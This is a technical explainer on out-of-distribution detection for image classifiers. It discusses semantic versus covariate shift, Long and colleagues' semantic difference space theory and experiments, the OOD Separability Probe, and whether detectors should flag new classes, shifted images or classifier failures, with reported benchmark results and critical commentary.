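Subtracting the style term accounts for only a small part of the near-OOD gain on DIGITS. Yang and colleagues also tested log p(x) alone and got 87.28%, so the subtraction added 1.2 points. Most of the improvement over MSP came from measuring how common an image's features are instead of how confident the classifier is. On far-OOD data the subtraction added 8.9 points, although the first-layer statistics alone scored 72.58%, better than SEM.

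The independence assumption is also doubtful. Without it, p(x) divided by p(xₙ) equals p(xₛ|xₙ), the probability of the content given the style. Suppose the training data contain many ships, nearly all in blue pictures, and many frogs in green ones. A ship in front of a green hillside has common content and a common style, but SEM gives it a low score because ships are rare among green pictures. If content and style were independent, the picture's colour would not affect the ship's score. Long and colleagues found that the two shifts are correlated in ImageNet-21K, at least by their measure.

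The subtraction can also overcorrect for style. It cancels the style exactly only if the last layer's features retain as much of it as the first layer's statistics do. If the later layers have discarded some of the style, a very strange style makes log p(xₙ) strongly negative but hardly changes log p(x), which raises the SEM score and makes the image look in-distribution. This would explain why SEM is weak on some far-OOD sets. On the COVID benchmark, its AUROC on CIFAR-10's photographs was 52.50%, close to chance. On DIGITS without the csID images, its AUROC was 77.26% on Textures, compared with 99.34% for MSP.

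The style term also showed that a detector could get a nearly perfect score on the standard MNIST benchmark without any information about which character or object an image shows. Used alone as an OOD score on DIGITS without csID images, the term had an AUROC of at least 99.79% on all six OOD datasets, even notMNIST and FashionMNIST, which are similar in style to MNIST.

### Reporting the shifts separately

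*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han) tests semantic shift and covariate shift on separate datasets and reports a score for each. Readers can then see which shift a detector responds to, which they can't tell from a pooled score. For example, a detector that scores about 61% on both ID and csID images could have the same pooled score as MSP on ImageNet-1K, 60.79%, but it would be much worse than MSP on ordinary photographs.

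A full-spectrum benchmark could report its two parts in the same way, with one AUROC for ID against OOD and another for csID against OOD. Anyone could then combine the two numbers with the formula, using a w that suits their own images. Splitting a pooled AUROC is harder because it requires the standard score and the exact size of every dataset. For ImageNet-1K, uncertainty about the size of ImageNet-V2 alone makes the result uncertain by four points.

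The case for pooling is that a deployed detector applies a single threshold to every image. It can't use a lenient threshold for sketches and a strict one for photographs unless another system identifies which is which. But AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so even the pooled AUROC doesn't show how the detector performs at the threshold an engineer picks. A benchmark could show this by fixing the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ID images and listing the share of each group that the detector flags as OOD. If it flagged 40% of csID images and 35% of near-OOD images, for example, readers would see that it wrongly flags csID images more often than it correctly flags near-OOD images.

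The right value of w also differs between users of the same classifier. In the COVID benchmark, the hospitals that supplied the training X-rays would mostly see ordinary ID images, so their w is close to 1. Every chest X-ray that the hospital in Hannover takes is a csID image, so its w is 0.

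## How the label set decides which kind of shift an image shows

Yang and colleagues count SVHN's photographs of house numbers as covariate-shifted ID (csID) in their full-spectrum benchmark built around MNIST's digits. Zhang and colleagues count the same photographs as far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier. A detector should accept a photographed 7 in the first case and flag it in the second.

Similarly, CIFAR-10's images are ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier and far-OOD for the digit classifier. Changing the label set can therefore move an image to another group even though the image stays the same.

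Everyone agrees on which kind of shift the example of digits and frogs shows, but people start to disagree when a broader class name would fit the training images as well as the official one.

### A cat for a dog-or-vehicle classifier

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues describe a classifier with two classes, dog and vehicle. Many of the features that separate dogs from vehicles, such as fur and legs, also separate other animals from vehicles, so the network may have learned to tell animals from vehicles. A cat belongs to a novel class if the known class is "dog", but is a new kind of animal within a known class if that class is in effect "animal".

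Yang and colleagues call the second reading a "semantically-grounded covariate shift". They compare it to subpopulation shift, where biased data collection lets one subgroup dominate a class. On this reading, the class was always "animal", but all its training pictures happened to show dogs. The training pictures are consistent with both readings, as with the sketches and foxes in the off-support argument.

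Yang and colleagues keep such cases out of ImageNet-OOD by reading each known class as broadly as the other known classes allow. They find the common WordNet ancestor of every pair of known classes, then move each class up the tree until it is one level below an ancestor it shares with another known class. In a simplified tree, the common ancestor of "dog" and "vehicle" might be "object", so "dog" widens to "animal" and cats can't serve as OOD images. If "cat" were also a known class, its common ancestor with "dog" might be "carnivore", and "dog" would widen only to "canine". Wolves would still be excluded, but rabbits could now serve as OOD images, even though no training image shows a rabbit in either case.

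### Directions that separate the known classes

Yang and colleagues' rule depends on WordNet's tree, which doesn't record what a network has learned. The 2026 version of *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, by Long, Zhang and colleagues, starts from training instead and derives semantic and covariate shift from the differences between the known classes. The same team made IS-OOD, which uses CLIP to measure both kinds of shift.

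In their simplest setting, each input is a list of d numbers, and each class is a cloud of points with the same spread in every direction around a centre μ. For k classes, the semantic difference space is

S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ}

The span contains every direction formed by scaling and adding these differences. The covariate space C contains every direction at right angles to S.

Here is the dog-or-vehicle classifier with three invented measurements. "Front length" is the length of an animal's muzzle or a vehicle's bonnet.

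| Class or image | Fur | Front length | Brightness | Difference from the dog centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (class centre) | 4 | 3 | 2 | none |
| Vehicle (class centre) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 in S |
| Dog at dusk | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 in C |
| Cat | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 in C |
| Pig | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 in S |
| Yak | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 in S |

The two class centres differ by (4, 0, 0), so S contains only the fur direction, and front length and brightness both belong to C. For this classifier, the cat is the same kind of change as the dog at dusk, since neither differs from an ordinary dog in fur.

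Adding "cat" as a third class adds front length to S, because dog and cat differ by (0, 2, 0), and leaves brightness as the only direction in C. A novel animal with a front length of 2 would then fall halfway between dog and cat, where the classifier is unsure.

The semantic space S has at most k − 1 dimensions for k classes, so with two classes it has only one dimension. With many more classes than input dimensions, S can fill the whole input space and leave no covariate space. The same feature can also belong to either space, depending on the label set. Long and colleagues note that the background of a picture is part of the covariate space for recognising objects, but not for recognising scenes.

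### Theorem 1

A linear classifier multiplies the input by a matrix of weights W and applies softmax. According to Proposition 1 in the paper, training shrinks the weights on covariate directions to zero. In the example, dogs and vehicles are equally bright on average, so brightness doesn't help the classifier tell them apart. Training also penalizes large weights, which pushes the weight on brightness towards zero.

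By the proof, each step multiplies such a weight by at most √(1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. If both are 0.01, halving the weight takes at most about 14,000 steps.

Theorem 1 follows from this. Take two classes with centres μ_a and μ_b and the same spread, whether or not they were in the training data:

if proj_S(μ_a − μ_b) = 0, then KL( f(N(μ_a, I)) ‖ f(N(μ_b, I)) ) = 0

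The first part means that the centres don't differ in any direction in S. KL measures how much two distributions differ, and zero means they are identical. The classifier's outputs for cats therefore follow the same distribution as its outputs for dogs, so a detector that uses only those outputs has an AUROC of 50%.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each class is a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction, and the class centres are linearly separable.
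- The classifier is linear, and training with the usual classification loss and weight penalty has converged.
- Throughout training, the classifier gives each class an average probability of 1/k. Long and colleagues say this requires balanced classes.
- If an input has a positive weight for a class, that input and the class's probability don't vary in opposite directions, and the reverse holds for negative weights. Long and colleagues find this intuitive but assume it because the exact calculation is too complex.

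The theorem's condition is necessary for detection but not sufficient. The pig in the table is halfway between the two classes, so MSP would flag it. The yak differs from dogs twice as much as the pig does, but in the direction away from vehicles, so the classifier would confidently classify it as a dog and MSP would rate it as more normal than most dogs.

Class centres also don't capture differences that cancel out on average. Suppose half the vehicle pictures were very bright and half very dark, while all the dog pictures were in between. Both classes could have the same average brightness, so brightness would fall in C, even though a nonlinear network could use it to tell the classes apart.

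The theorem limits only what a detector can learn from the classifier's outputs. A detector that compares the cat's measurements directly with those of the training dogs could still detect the shorter muzzle.

### A test with artificial data

Long and colleagues checked the theorem on points with four coordinates. The four known classes have centres at (±2, ±2, 2, 2), so they differ only in the first two coordinates, which make up S. They rotated all the data before training so that no single input coordinate belonged to just one of the two spaces. They compared novel classes with the known class centred on (2, 2, 2, 2).

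| Centre of the novel class | Shift in S | Shift in C | MSP, AUROC | EBO, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| (2, 2, −2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 51.4 | 50.2 |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 0 | 5.7 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| (0, 2, 2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 78.4 | 75.2 |
| (0, 2, −2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 78.6 | 73.2 |
| (0, 2, −2, −2) | 2 | 5.7 | 79.5 | 73.7 |

The first row is a control in which the "novel" class has exactly the same distribution as the known one, so every detector should score about 50%. The second and third rows test the theorem, and both detectors again score at chance, even with a shift of 5.7 standard deviations. A shift of only 2 standard deviations inside S raises MSP to 78.4%.

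All the novel classes with a shift in S are centred halfway between two known classes, where MSP works best. None lies beyond a known class, as the yak does. A novel class at (4, 4, 2, 2) would also have a shift in S, but MSP would probably score below 50% on it.

Long and colleagues left out detectors that work on features, because the features here are the raw coordinates and would reveal the answer. They also built the data to satisfy the theorem's main assumptions. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training gets close to the theoretical limit in this setting, but photographs and deep networks need separate tests.

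### From linear classifiers to deep networks

For networks in general, Long and colleagues replace the class centres with a function g that gives the correct label scores for an input. S then contains the features of the input that g depends on, and C contains the rest. For a classifier of dog breeds, ear shape and coat texture belong to S, while lighting belongs to C.

Theorem 2 limits how strongly a trained network f can respond to a covariate input c, such as brightness:

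|∂f/∂c| ≤ 4ε / (p · P · K · (b − a)²)

ε is an upper limit on the average training loss, and a and b are the ends of a range of c. P is the probability that an input falls in the region under study, p is the lowest probability density of c within the range, and K is a constant that depends on the loss function. As ε approaches zero, so does the limit. The idea is that if brightness has no effect on the correct answer, a network that responds strongly to it must make errors somewhere in the range, which would raise the loss.

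The theorem no longer requires a linear classifier or Gaussian classes, but it does require that the inputs vary independently and that the network's response to c is constant within the region. Long and colleagues describe it as a conceptual extension of the linear case, not a full account of how deep networks train.

The independence assumption is hard to satisfy with photographs. If most ships in the training data are on blue water, the colour blue helps a network find ships, even though painting the water green wouldn't change the correct label.

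The bound also covers only values of c that occur in training. If the training data contain no sketches, p is zero for the sketch style and the formula divides by zero, so it places no limit on the network's response to sketches. A linear classifier avoids this problem because its weights are the same for every input, but a deep network's output can be unaffected by style among the training photographs and still change sharply on a sketch.

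### The same images labelled by object or by style

To test the idea on real images, Long and colleagues used DomainNet, where every picture has both an object label and a style label. They chose 300 of 350 object classes and five of six styles for training. On these pictures they trained two ResNet-50 models from scratch, one to classify objects and the other to classify styles.

The researchers tested each network once on pictures of the other 50 objects in the five familiar styles and once on pictures of the 300 familiar objects in the sixth style. They ran three versions of the experiment, with Quickdraw (quick doodles), Infograph (infographics) and Clipart as the unseen style, and redrew the split of objects for the two later versions. The table gives MSP's AUROC.

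| Unseen style | Novel objects, after object training | Novel objects, after style training | Novel style, after object training | Novel style, after style training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw | 75.1 | 51.4 | 80.4 | 94.8 |
| Infograph | 76.3 | 51.7 | 76.2 | 82.4 |
| Clipart | 73.1 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 84.5 |

A clip-art dog belongs to a known class for the object classifier but to a novel class for the style classifier. MSP's scores on Clipart, 53.0% for the object classifier and 84.5% for the style classifier, fit that difference well.

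The results were even more consistent for novel objects, where all the detectors tested scored between 49% and 53% after style training, whichever style was missing. A better detector didn't help, because the network could learn to predict style labels while learning little about objects. Three other random splits of the objects gave similar results, with MSP averaging 74.5% after object training and 52.3% after style training.

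Detection of novel styles follows the pattern less closely. With Infograph as the unseen style, three of the ten detectors did worse after style training than after object training; ODIN, for example, fell from 63.7% to 50.9%. With Quickdraw, KNN fell from 88.0% to 53.9%, and its score after style training varied by about 19 points between runs. Long and colleagues suggest that in a network organised by style, the features of the unseen style may lie close to those of a known one. If so, training on labels that match the shift can help one detector pick up the shift and hinder another.

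KNN's results also show that networks keep some information their labels make unnecessary. When networks were trained on object labels, KNN had an AUROC of 73.7% on Clipart, compared with 53.0% for MSP. KNN measures distances between features, which evidently still contained information about style that had little effect on the softmax output that MSP uses.

### A hundred breeds or one dog class

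The second experiment keeps the subject the same and changes the granularity of the labels. ImageNet-1K has 126 dog classes by Long and colleagues' count. They picked 100 of them at random and used them in two training tasks:

- In the merged task, all 100 breeds form a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things.
- In the separate task, each of the 100 breeds is a class of its own, and there are no other classes.

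The researchers tested both 100-class networks on the 26 remaining breeds, using pictures of the 100 training breeds as the ID data, and separately on 20 classes that aren't dogs. These are the AUROCs for three detectors.

| Detector | Novel breeds, merged | Novel breeds, separate | Novel objects, merged | Novel objects, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.4 | 74.0 | 81.1 | 95.2 |
| EBO | 52.2 | 76.2 | 80.7 | 97.8 |
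| KNN | 50.3 | 75.4 | 74.7 | 98.0 |

If huskies are among the 26 remaining breeds, a husky belongs to a known class but looks unfamiliar in the merged task, and belongs to a novel class in the separate task. The merged network's score of about 50% is therefore good if "dog" means any dog, and a failure only if the network was expected to flag new breeds. None of the 15 detectors scored above 53% on novel breeds after merged training. Nine training runs gave nearly the same averages for MSP, 51.6% and 73.9%.

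Long and colleagues conclude from this that an unseen dog breed is a reasonable OOD image for ImageNet-1K, whose labels distinguish many breeds, but a poor one for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has a single dog class, so training on it doesn't require a network to learn the differences between breeds.

More surprisingly, a network trained only to tell dog breeds apart is very good at detecting novel objects (things that aren't dogs), although none of its labels distinguish dogs from anything else. Long and colleagues explain that a picture of an ice cream contains no information about breed, so it is easy to separate from the known breeds. They say this is why detectors do well on far-OOD data.

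That explanation works if an object without breed features falls between the known classes, but some such objects don't. In the invented dog-or-vehicle example, a stone has no fur, so it falls at the same point in S as a vehicle. Such coincidences are probably rarer with many classes, because an object has to match one breed on many features.

The comparison between the two networks on novel objects is also uneven because the merged network has a harder task. It has to distinguish new objects from dogs and 99 other classes, some of which may resemble the new objects, while the separate network only has to distinguish new objects from dogs. This may explain part of the merged network's lower score.

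### Why an object classifier notices doodles

The Quickdraw result is hard to reconcile with the theory. The object classifier did not need style to do its task, yet MSP detected the doodles with an AUROC of 80.4%. If style belonged entirely to the covariate space and the theorem applied, the AUROC would have been about 50%.

Long and colleagues conclude that part of the change from the training styles to Quickdraw lies inside the semantic difference space. A doodle simplifies shape and leaves out colour and texture, and an object classifier uses all three. As evidence, they measured the object classifier's accuracy on each unseen style.

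| Unseen style | Accuracy on the five training styles | Accuracy on the unseen style | MSP's AUROC for the unseen style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw | 69.4% | 14.5% | 80.4% |
| Infograph | 73.9% | 21.9% | 76.2% |
| Clipart | 70.8% | 61.7% | 53.0% |

The more accuracy the classifier lost on a style, the better MSP detected that style. Clip art probably keeps enough of the colour, shading and detail of the training styles for the network to recognise the objects, and for the same reason it looks mostly familiar. Long and colleagues infer that generalising to a new style and detecting it conflict to some extent.

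The ordering fits their account, but it covers only three styles, and a simpler explanation fits it equally well. MSP tends to be lower when a classifier is wrong, and the classifier misclassified about 85% of the doodles. That alone could raise the AUROC for Quickdraw, whatever space the shift belongs to.

A doodle of a dog still shows a dog, so by the usual definition its shift is purely covariate. In Long and colleagues' framework, the shift is semantic because the doodle changes features that the classifier uses to recognise dogs. If they are right, the name "semantic difference space" is misleading here, because the framework predicts which changes a network will respond to, and those can include changes that don't affect the correct label.

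### Whether the space can be known in advance

The explanation for Quickdraw came after the result. Under the theory, a shift that a detector finds must be inside the space, and one it misses may be outside. Unless researchers can locate the space independently of the detector's results, no outcome on a new style could count against the theory.

They can locate it in the artificial data because they chose the class centres. For photographs, the definition relies on g, the function that gives the correct labels, which nobody can write down. A person can guess that an object classifier depends on shape and a style classifier on brushwork, but would not have predicted the 27-point gap between Quickdraw and Clipart from that guess.

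The theory makes falsifiable predictions, including that changing the labels on the same pictures will change what the network detects, and in which direction. The experiments with novel objects and novel breeds confirm this for all the detectors. For unseen styles, one could measure the drop in accuracy on a few labelled examples and use it to predict the AUROC before running a detector. This would be a fairer test than measuring both and then comparing them, though it requires examples of the new style.

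Li and colleagues raise a related difficulty for detectors that use features. They argue that only a few feature dimensions help separate ID from OOD data, and that a model typically can't identify them without seeing OOD data. In the example, someone who knows that S contains fur and front length still can't tell which of the two will distinguish the next novel animal.

A result about networks trained without labels also supports the idea that a detector can't find what training ignored. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that detection must fail when the features such a network relies on are independent of the features that determine the label. The paper calls this "label blindness". The style classifier's failure on novel objects is closely similar, although that network was trained with style labels.

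The paper adds that benchmarks can hide the problem. When the ID and OOD pictures hardly overlap in appearance, a detector can succeed by using features unrelated to the label. For example, if the 50 novel objects in DomainNet had all been doodles, the style classifier would probably have seemed able to detect new objects.

Some of a detector's responses to appearance don't come from the labels. In *ImageNet-OOD*, detectors tended to flag blurred images even when they ran on networks with random weights, which had learned no classes. Training may weaken such tendencies without removing them, so when a detector flags a change in appearance, that doesn't prove the label set made the network sensitive to it.

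### The OOD Separability Probe

Long and colleagues also offer a tool for judging benchmarks, the OOD Separability Probe (OSP). It asks how well a simple classifier could separate the ID and OOD images if it had examples of both:

1. Take a trained network and freeze the part that turns images into features.
2. Train a linear classifier, the probe, on those features. It learns to separate half of the OOD images from an equal number of ID images.
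3. Measure the probe's AUROC for ID against OOD images. This number is the OOD separability.

The paper argues that a very high value suggests the benchmark is too easy, while a very low value suggests the "OOD" images may not differ from the known classes in any way the network can represent. It tests eight datasets, including three that show known classes, on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The table compares the probe with the best of ten ordinary detectors on each dataset.

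| Dataset | Contents | Probe | Best detector | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | novel classes | 99.8 | 97.9 | 1.9 |
| Textures | novel classes | 99.3 | 97.5 | 1.8 |
| OpenImage-O | novel classes | 97.1 | 93.8 | 3.3 |
| NINCO | novel classes | 93.6 | 85.2 | 8.4 |
| SSB-hard | novel classes | 96.8 | 77.2 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet-C | known classes, corrupted | 98.7 | 86.2 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet-R | known classes, renditions | 96.4 | 88.5 | 7.9 |
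| ImageNet-V2 | known classes, collected again | 66.5 | 58.9 | 7.6 |

Long and colleagues conclude that iNaturalist and Textures are nearly solved and now serve mainly as basic checks. They consider SSB-hard the most worthwhile target for research because the features contain a difference that current detectors miss. This judgment rests on the gap between the probe's score and the detectors' scores. The probe's score alone, a separability of 96.8%, would make SSB-hard look easier than NINCO, but every detector in the comparison did worse on SSB-hard.

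The high values for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R are harder to interpret because both datasets contain images of known classes, which a detector of new classes should accept. Long and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet-1K may have introduced unintended factors into the semantic difference space, and that anyone who wants the network to accept these images should design the training more carefully.

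The probe can't establish that, because its input contains more information than the classifier's output. A ResNet-50's last layer turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in the feature space have no effect on the logits. The probe can still use those directions, so it might identify a painting from a feature that plays no part in naming the object. Such a feature would belong to the covariate space as Theorem 1 describes it. Long and colleagues chose a linear probe because the network's own last layer is linear, but the two layers needn't use the same directions.

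The probe also has a large advantage over an ordinary detector because it is trained on half the dataset, while an ordinary detector is trained without any OOD images. Unless the two halves contain different classes, the probe is also tested on the same "novel" classes it was trained on. The gap of 19.6 points on SSB-hard is therefore an optimistic estimate of how much a better detector could gain.

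By the formula for contaminated test sets, the probe's score of 96.8% on SSB-hard means that at most about 6% of the images are indistinguishable from ID images to the network. Many of the others could still show a known object somewhere in the scene.

The probe's scores are fairly stable. Training it on 10% of the OOD images instead of half lowered its AUROC by 1.4 points on SSB-hard, 3.7 on NINCO and 6.0 on ImageNet-V2. A small nonlinear probe scored slightly higher on every dataset, and the datasets ranked in nearly the same order. A ViT-B/16 transformer also gave high separability on every dataset except ImageNet-V2, where it was 62.4%.

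The probe's score barely changed with the network, but the ordinary detectors' scores changed much more. SCALE, the best detector on SSB-hard with the ResNet-50, fell from 77.2% to 55.2% with the transformer. Long and colleagues argue that the choice of OOD data matters more than the choice of detector. Most of their ResNet-50 results fit this claim, but with the transformer, detectors' scores on NINCO alone ranged from 35.9% to 87.5%.

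In a last experiment, they merged ImageNet-1K's classes into their parent categories and trained the network again. The probe and the best detectors both scored lower overall. A user who needs only broad categories may therefore get better detection by training on the fine labels and combining the predictions afterwards. A classifier trained this way would also be more likely to flag an unfamiliar breed, even if the user's only category is "dog".

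## Whether images with changed appearance should be flagged

A pencil sketch of a dog belongs to a known class if "dog" is in the label set, but whether a detector should flag it is a separate question. In their 2022 full-spectrum paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that researchers agreed detectors should flag new classes but disagreed about images that had changed only in appearance. Earlier benchmarks either left such images out or counted them as OOD.

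### Three rules for the same sketch

New-class detection flags an image only if its class is outside the label set, so it accepts the sketch. Yang and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that the main goal of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues add that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a dog unknown just because the picture looks unusual. They also point out that a system usually withholds its answer for a flagged image or marks it as unreliable, so a classifier that can recognise blurred dogs is of little use on them if they are flagged.

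Shift detection flags any departure from the training distribution, including the sketch. Hsu and colleagues followed this rule in *Generalized ODIN*, which Yang and colleagues describe in the ImageNet-OOD paper as the first OOD detection paper to consider covariate shift. Viviers and colleagues built their detector specifically for covariate shift, such as sensor noise. The rule suits an engineer who wants to know that a camera is failing even while the classifier still classifies its images correctly. Taken literally, the rule also makes ImageNet-V2 OOD, although its makers tried to repeat ImageNet's collection process.

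Failure detection flags whatever the classifier gets wrong. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) object that most research considers only new classes and ignores other causes of unreliable predictions. They propose to flag the examples that a deployed model is "unable to predict correctly", whatever the cause.

Yang and colleagues name other papers that take this view, including *Out-of-distribution detection is not all you need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2023) and *A call to reflect on evaluation practices for failure detection in image classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2023). Yang and colleagues say that Jaeger and colleagues want one benchmark for every method meant to warn of a mistake, and that it should take the classifier's accuracy into account.

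The table applies the three rules to the four images for the cat-or-dog classifier and adds two rows in which the classifier mislabels a dog.

| Image | Classifier's label | New-class detection | Shift detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | dog | accept | accept | accept |
| Photograph of a dog | cat | accept | accept | flag |
| Pencil sketch of a dog | dog | accept | flag | accept |
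| Pencil sketch of a dog | cat | accept | flag | flag |
| Photograph of a fox | dog | flag | flag | flag |
| Close-up of striped cloth | cat | flag | flag | flag |

In the earlier example, MSP flagged the sketch, which the classifier had labelled "dog" with a probability of 0.62. That flag is correct for shift detection but an error for the other two goals. If the classifier had instead labelled the sketch "cat" with the same probability, the MSP score would have been the same, but the flag would have been correct for failure detection.

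### Accepting mostly wrong answers

The best evidence for failure detection comes from *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023), in which a ResNet-50 correctly labelled 76.18% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs but only 54.35% of the full-spectrum pool, which adds the csID images. A perfect new-class detector would accept every image in that pool, and the ResNet-50 would mislabel about 46% of them.

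The accuracy on csID images alone follows from the sizes of the two groups. Assuming, as in the pooled AUROC calculation, that there are 45,000 ordinary photographs and 50,000 csID images:

- correct labels in the pool: 95,000 × 54.35% ≈ 51,630
- correct labels on ordinary photographs: 45,000 × 76.18% ≈ 34,280
- correct labels on csID images: 51,630 − 34,280 = 17,350, or about 35% of 50,000

Accepting every csID image would therefore mean accepting about 32,650 wrong labels and 17,350 right ones. If the pool contains all three versions of ImageNet-V2, accuracy on csID images is about 40%, so most labels are still wrong. A detector that flagged the mislabelled images would spare users those errors, but a full-spectrum benchmark would penalise it.

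Defenders of new-class detection can answer that the classifier, rather than the detector, makes these errors. Zhang and colleagues require an ideal system to recognise whether an image's class is known and, separately, to label the image accurately if it is. On this view, the remedy for a mislabelled sketch is a better classifier. But even the most accurate augmentation method they tested, DeepAugment, reached only 57.82% on the pool, which implies about 41% on csID images.

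### A test set that depends on the classifier

Failure detection has its own problem as a basis for a benchmark, because whether an image should be flagged depends on the classifier's answer. On the 45,000 ordinary photographs, the ResNet-50 is 76.18% accurate and a Swin-T transformer 81.59%, so a failure detector should flag about 10,700 photographs for the ResNet-50 and 8,300 for the Swin-T. At least 2,400 photographs should therefore be flagged for one classifier but not the other, although the pictures and the label set are the same.

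The two networks' AUROCs are then results on different tests, and comparing them could even favour the worse system. If the Swin-T avoids the ResNet-50's most obvious mistakes, its remaining mistakes may be harder to detect, and its detector could get a lower AUROC even though the classifier is wrong less often. This is a good reason to report accuracy alongside the detector's score.

A failure-detection score also doesn't separately measure how well a detector finds new classes. Suppose half the images that a detector should flag show new classes, and the other half show known classes that the classifier mislabelled. One detector has an AUROC of 90% on the new classes and 70% on the mistakes, while another has the reverse. Both score 80% overall, but the first is much better at finding new classes. That matters to an engineer looking for classes to add to the training data, a use that Yang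 and colleagues give as a reason to keep testing new-class detection.

Dependence on a particular classifier is not a drawback for someone who will deploy only that classifier. Averly and Chao subtitle their paper "A Model-Specific Perspective". The dependence is a problem when a benchmark compares detectors across several classifiers.

### The same detectors under both goals

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors under both goals, using 13 convolutional networks. The images of new classes came from ImageNet-OOD, and the images of known classes were either ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs or renditions from ImageNet-R. The table gives the average AUROC for seven of the detectors.

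| Detector | New-class, ImageNet-1K | Failure, ImageNet-1K | New-class, ImageNet-R | Failure, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 86.9 | 48.0 | 76.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7 | 84.8 | 36.3 | 71.5 |
| Max-Logit | 80.5 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 68.9 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 83.1 | 38.9 | 66.4 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 82.5 | 35.9 | 67.1 |
| ASH-B | 79.5 | 81.0 | 46.2 | 71.7 |
| ReAct | 63.4 | 65.7 | 35.0 | 47.9 |

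On ordinary photographs, the newer detectors beat MSP at new-class detection by at most 0.9 points. At failure detection, MSP came first on all five pairs of datasets in the study, including these two. MSP tends to flag renditions that the classifier mislabels, which is an error in new-class detection but is correct in failure detection. This is why its score on ImageNet-R rises from 48.0% on the first task to 76.1% on the second.

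Max-Logit does better than MSP at one goal and worse at the other, although both goals require a detector to flag new classes. To find out why, Yang and colleagues split the known-class photographs into those the classifier labelled correctly and those it mislabelled, then calculated an AUROC for each pair of groups.

| Detector | Correctly labelled against new classes | Mislabelled against new classes | Correctly labelled against mislabelled |
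|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 54.7 | 86.4 |
| Max-Logit | 86.3 | 61.8 | 77.7 |
| Energy | 85.4 | 62.4 | 76.2 |

Max-Logit is no better than MSP at separating new classes from photographs that the classifier labels correctly. Its advantage over MSP comes from accepting more of the photographs that the classifier mislabels. Yang and colleagues call this the opposite of what a failure detector should do. It is still an improvement in new-class detection, where a dog that the classifier calls a cat should be accepted as a known class.

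Flagging an image that the classifier labels correctly is an error in both new-class detection and failure detection. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 75% of ImageNet-OOD. The table gives the percentage of correctly labelled images that each detector also flagged at that threshold.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
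| Max-Logit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| KNN | 57.8 | 92.3 | 83.1 |

ViM flags 85.3% of the corrupted images that the classifier labelled correctly, compared with 53.6% for MSP. Those flags count as successes only if the task is shift detection.

### Whether detecting new classes makes a classifier worse

A system for new-class detection should recognise known classes in unfamiliar forms and also flag new classes. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang and colleagues argue that many leading detectors do the second in a way that makes them worse at the first. They looked mainly at methods that train a classifier on extra "outlier" images from other classes. One such method, Entropy, trains the classifier to give every known class equal probability on those images.

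The next table gives their 2024 results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The noisy images are CIFAR-10 test images with added Gaussian noise. The last column is FPR@95, with ID images as the positives. POEM is another method that trains on outliers, and DUL is the paper's own method.

| Method | Outlier images | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images | Novel images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
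| MSP | none | 96.11 | 87.35 | 41.96 |
| Entropy | ImageNet-RC | 96.04 | 72.57 | 6.63 |
| POEM | ImageNet-RC | 94.32 | 78.89 | 3.32 |
| DUL | ImageNet-RC | 96.02 | 88.01 | 5.89 |
| Entropy | TIN-597 | 95.94 | 80.51 | 11.60 |
| POEM | TIN-597 | 95.44 | 83.17 | 24.34 |
| DUL | TIN-597 | 96.06 | 87.93 | 6.87 |

With ImageNet-RC as the outliers, Entropy cuts the share of accepted novel images from 42% to under 7%, but it also loses almost 15 points of accuracy on noisy images. Its accuracy on clean images hardly changes, so a benchmark that reports only clean accuracy would not show this loss.

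Zhang and colleagues explain the loss with a lower bound:

loss on csID images ≥ C − √2 · √(L − log K) − 2d

L is the penalty for uneven predictions on novel-class images. Its minimum is log K, which a classifier reaches by giving all K known classes the same probability. C is a constant that depends on the two kinds of data and on the set of possible classifiers. The last term, d, is small if a change in the classifier's behaviour on novel images tends to carry over to csID images.

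Training that pushes L down to log K removes the middle term and so raises the lowest loss the classifier can have on csID images. If d is large, the bound places no useful limit on the loss. Zhang and colleagues think a small d is realistic because novel images are so diverse that some will resemble csID images.

The bound concerns the cross-entropy loss, not accuracy; the evidence for lower accuracy comes from the experiments. A classifier that gives "dog" a probability of 0.19 and each of nine other classes 0.09 still labels a dog correctly, but its loss is about 1.66, compared with 0.09 if it had given "dog" 0.91. The theorem therefore predicts less confidence on csID images, which would lead MSP to flag more of them.

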